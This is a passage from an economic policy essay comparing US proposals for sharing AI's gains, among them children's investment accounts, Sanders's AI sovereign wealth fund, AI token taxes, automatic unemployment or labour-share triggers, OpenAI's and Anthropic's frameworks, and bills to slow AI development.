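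The accounts may even widen the gap between rich and poor children, because families can add up to $5,000 a year. At the same 5% return, a child whose parents contribute the maximum for 18 years would have about $143,000, about sixty times as much as a child with only the government's deposit. Better-off families also signed up faster. InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) reports that in June, families earning under $200,000 held 86% of the accounts, though they make up about 95% of households with children.

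Automatic enrolment from 1 October should close the gap in sign-ups. It will cover up to 60 million children, according to CBS News' *Trump Accounts will automatically be created for up to 60 million kids* (2026), but most of them were born too early for the $1,000 and will start with an empty account. Even empty accounts would give Congress a way to distribute shares or dividends, at least to children, if it ever decides to.

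### Half the stock of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI computing, data centres or advanced robotics. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, each company would have to give 50% of its stock to a public fund and separate its AI business from its other operations. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt the public.

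Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* values the fund at $7 trillion and sets a yearly payout of 5%. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans if the whole payout goes out as cash. The bill also allows the payout to be spent on health care, education or housing.

It is much less clear that the fund would have $350 billion to pay out. The bill forbids it to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies aren't profitable. The public would own half the shares, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they paid 1% of their value, which is close to the average for large American companies, the fund would receive $70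 billion, or about $200 a person. The commission could vote for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on chips and data centres.

Even the full $350 billion is about 1.1% of GDP. In the earlier example, where the labour share drops to 45% without faster growth, compensating workers would take 15% of GDP. The fund does have a great advantage over a fund that acquires 1% of companies' shares each year, because it would own half the shares almost at once. If the companies became ten times as valuable, so would the public's stake, without Congress passing anything else.

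Court challenges would probably keep the transfer from meeting the 90-day deadline. The Congressional Research Service notes that the companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, but doesn't explain the grounds. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* calls the transfer most likely an illegal taking of private property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Courts don't usually treat a tax as a taking, and the bill labels the transfer an excise tax, but a tax that consists of half a company, including voting rights, would severely strain that distinction. If judges ordered compensation at market prices, the government would owe $7 trillion, more than a fifth of GDP.

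Companies would have strong reason to sue, because the penalty for not handing over the stock is very small for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. The penalty is $1 million on top of the stock itself, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

Leddy also reports two objections from Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute. The first is that a government that owns part of an AI company can't regulate it neutrally, since it also buys from the company, taxes it and investigates it. The second is that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers the second by arguing that AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective work, so the public has a claim on them too. That is a moral argument for the tax and may not help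 much in court.

### Taxes to pay for jobs and benefits

On 6 August 2026, Democratic Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that while unemployment is 5% or less, a company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens it processes and 3% of its AI revenue, and that both rates would rise with unemployment.

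Taking the higher of the two prevents companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token, as one of the bill's defenders points out in an interview on TaxProf Blog. Models that anyone can download and run are harder to tax. A company using one would owe the tax only if it did so to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. The tax office would therefore have to establish why the company installed the model. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance had a similar problem in deciding whether imports had caused a layoff.

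At its starting rate, the tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI sales. If a job costs $60,000 a year, including the health insurance and paid leave that the bill requires, $3 billion would pay for 50,000 jobs. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers, the tax will raise little, and if it is right, the country will need the money. Her argument is good as long as workers' losses take the form of unemployment.

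Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced his AI Horizon Fund bill on 24 September 2026, a year after he first proposed the fund in a policy plan, *Kelly Releases AI for America*. The bill would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' excess profits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it later, so help could begin before the new taxes raised much money.

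Among other things, the money would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous pay for 26 weeks. For someone who earned $1,000 a week and would otherwise get half of that, the increase is worth $6,500. The initial $30 billion could pay for this increase for about 4.6 million such people if the fund spent it on nothing else. But unemployment insurance generally goes to people who have lost a job, so it would not help graduates who never get a first one, and the payroll data suggest that AI has harmed this group most so far.

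In February 2026, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, planned a bill that would trigger an automatic response across the federal government if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026).

| Measure | Who and when | What it would do | What sets it off | From law to first effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
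| Children's accounts | Signed by Trump, July 2025 | Invest $1,000 for each child born 2025–2028 | Birth | 1 year to the first deposit, about 18 to the first withdrawal | In force |
| A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sanders, June 2026 | Put half of large AI companies' stock in a public fund | $200 million in yearly AI sales | 90 days to the transfer, or years if courts intervene | Not passed |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, August 2026 | Tax AI to pay for jobs | Low tax from the start, higher if unemployment passes 5% | About 1 year to the tax, longer to the jobs | Not passed |
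| AI Horizon Fund | Kelly, September 2026 | Tax AI and advertising to pay for benefits and training | Losing a job, for the higher benefits | Depends on how soon Congress provides the $30 billion | Not passed |
| Automatic jobs response | Schatz, planned in February 2026 | Make federal agencies give priority to employment | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | At least six months after unemployment rises | Not passed |

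The one-year wait for the token tax comes from *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, PRIA's summary of the bill. Roll Call reported in September that neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor. Casar's had gained a fourth supporter, Representative Ro Khanna. Democrats will need to agree on one of these three plans, or another, before they can use their new majorities to pass it.

### What the AI companies propose

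OpenAI published its own ideas in a twelve-page paper on 6 April 2026. According to The Decoder, they include a public wealth fund that pays citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week. On the page that introduces the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". A hostile commentary, *Policy Analysis*, points out that OpenAI proposes no tax rates and no thresholds for its automatic safety net. Without those numbers, nobody can work out what OpenAI would pay or when.

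OpenAI became more specific in the summer. It may give the US government 5% of its stock and wants other AI companies to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), though the talks were at a very early stage. A 5% stake would be worth $50 billion for each trillion dollars of OpenAI's value, or about $147 per American. A yearly payout of 5% on that would be about $7 each. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% instead of 50%, his $1,000 would fall to about $100. Tom's Hardware notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't indicated that they would take part.

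OpenAI would benefit too, because, as Axios points out, the government would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model, and the offer became public days after Washington had delayed the release of one. The government could acquire a donated stake quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains that in 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel without a new vote in Congress, by using money left over from an existing programme. Sharing the proceeds with citizens would take longer, because the law limits the children's accounts to low-cost funds that track an index of American shares, and Congress would probably have to change it before they could hold OpenAI stock directly.

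Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework in June, which ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, the government would extend the children's accounts towards all working-age adults and offer wage insurance and training. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and support people who had used up their benefits or couldn't find a first job. Above historical peaks (about 25% in the United States), it would consider a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes, including on AI use.

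Anthropic argues that capital accounts have to begin before the damage is visible because they grow slowly, and it accepts that they won't help people who lose their jobs soon. An account needs $240,000 to produce $1,000 a month at a 5% return. Giving every adult an account that size would take about $64 trillion, more than a third of all American household wealth.

The framework would require the least from AI companies at the beginning. Anthropic writes that it is willing to pay its fair share, but it doesn't yet advocate any particular tax on AI, and possible taxes appear only in the framework's final stage. A government that waited for record unemployment to start drafting a tax would collect the money several years into the crisis. Anthropic benefits from this order, but it also argues that a temporary shock and a permanent fall in the demand for labour call for different policies, and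 that nobody can yet tell which is coming.

### Britain, China and New York

Other governments have also bought stakes in AI, mostly to build up an industry. In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund to support AI start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about £7 per resident. China has invested in AI companies through state-backed funds for more than a decade, often in return for a say in decisions. One study of Chinese AI companies with both government and private venture capital found that 71% had received the government's money first. Either country could later decide to share its returns with the public, but these investments weren't made for that purpose, and a larger state portfolio doesn't by itself give people any money.

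According to OnLabor, New York Governor Kathy Hochul tried to improve the evidence on AI layoffs in January 2025. She told the state's labour department to add a checkbox to the notices that employers file before large layoffs, requiring them to declare whether AI was the cause. A governor could do this without waiting for a new tax or spending programme. But like the counts of AI layoffs, the answers depend on employers' honesty and miss the jobs that companies never fill.

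### Laws that wait for a number to move

With an automatic trigger, legislators agree in advance on a payment and on an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, and the payment starts when the indicator crosses a threshold. If this works, most of the policy delay is over before the harm begins. A trigger may also make a tax easier to pass, because people who doubt that AI will take many jobs can vote for it without expecting it to take effect. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* makes this case for a tax on corporate equity that would start only if an index of job disruption indicated a crisis as bad as the Great Depression.

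The United States already has some experience with triggers. Since 1970, a programme called Extended Benefits has lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic notes that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

Nearly all the AI proposals use unemployment too, and it could fail completely as a trigger. Take the earlier example again, in which the labour share falls from 60% to 45% in ten years without faster growth, and suppose that unemployment stays at 4% throughout because people who lose good jobs take worse ones. The proposals would respond like this:

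| Proposal | Response over the ten years |
|---|---|
| Schatz's automatic response | None |
| Casar's token tax | Stays at its lowest rates, and raises more only if AI sales grow |
| Anthropic's framework | Never gets past accounts, wage insurance and training |
| Equity tax in a Depression-level crisis | Probably none, depending on what the index measures |
| Kelly's unemployment benefits | Only for people between jobs |
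| Sanders's fund | Pays out anyway, because it doesn't depend on job losses |

Anthropic tells governments to watch the labour share as one of several signals, but a fall in the share does not trigger any action under its framework.

A trigger based on the labour share would do far better. Suppose the share falls from 60% by 1.5 points a year, and the law pays workers 1% of GDP for every point by which the three-year average is below 60%. In the third year, the share is 55.5% and the average is 57%, so workers get 3% of GDP. By the tenth year, they get 13.5%, and the share has fallen by 15 points. A government that began without a law and took seven years to act would pay nothing until the share had dropped by 10.5 points. The law would also need a tax that rose with the payments, presumably on capital income, or the payments would add to the national debt.

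False alarms would be expensive. The labour share fell by about 0.9 points in the latest year, partly because prices jumped. That fall would lower a three-year average by 0.3 points and release nearly $100 billion a year.

A trigger based on the labour share can also fail to respond to a disaster. The share rose in the Depression, when an unemployment trigger would have taken effect almost at once, and in Crafts's figures for Britain from 1800 to 1830, when pay hardly grew. A law triggered by any one of three measures (unemployment, the labour share or typical pay after inflation) would cover all these cases, but it would also take effect more often, and opponents would object to that.

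Passing a law early doesn't guarantee that it will take effect. In 2010 Congress passed a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. It postponed the tax twice and then repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Automatic benefits have a better record. In 1972 Congress made Social Security pensions rise with prices, starting in 1975, and they still do. The people who would pay a delayed tax have years to lobby against it, while the people who would gain may not know it yet. This is a reason to start with a small tax and a small payment, as Casar's bill does with its tax, and let both grow.

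### Slowing AI down

Some legislators would rather lengthen the transition. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by permanently forbidding superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. By that definition, the ban might already apply to models on sale today, as the libertarian magazine Reason has argued.

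Sanders also has a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws to prevent job displacement, among other conditions, Gizmodo reports. It is the only one of these measures that links the speed of AI to the distribution of its gains. Companies that wanted to build would have a reason to support a deal with workers. The moratorium would give the whole country the leverage that towns already have when they refuse a data centre.

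On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They would measure ability by perplexity, which is roughly how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. The two companies haven't yet agreed on a measure or a limit.

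All these proposals are mainly about safety. Under a cap on the most capable models, companies could still adopt existing AI, which can do a good deal of office work, so jobs might keep disappearing at much the same rate for several years. Meanwhile, the cap would hold back the more powerful systems that are supposed to make the economy rich enough to compensate everyone. To give workers more time, a government would have to slow the use of AI in workplaces as well as its development. Anthropic says it would support such rules, applied equally to every company, once unemployment reached about 10%.
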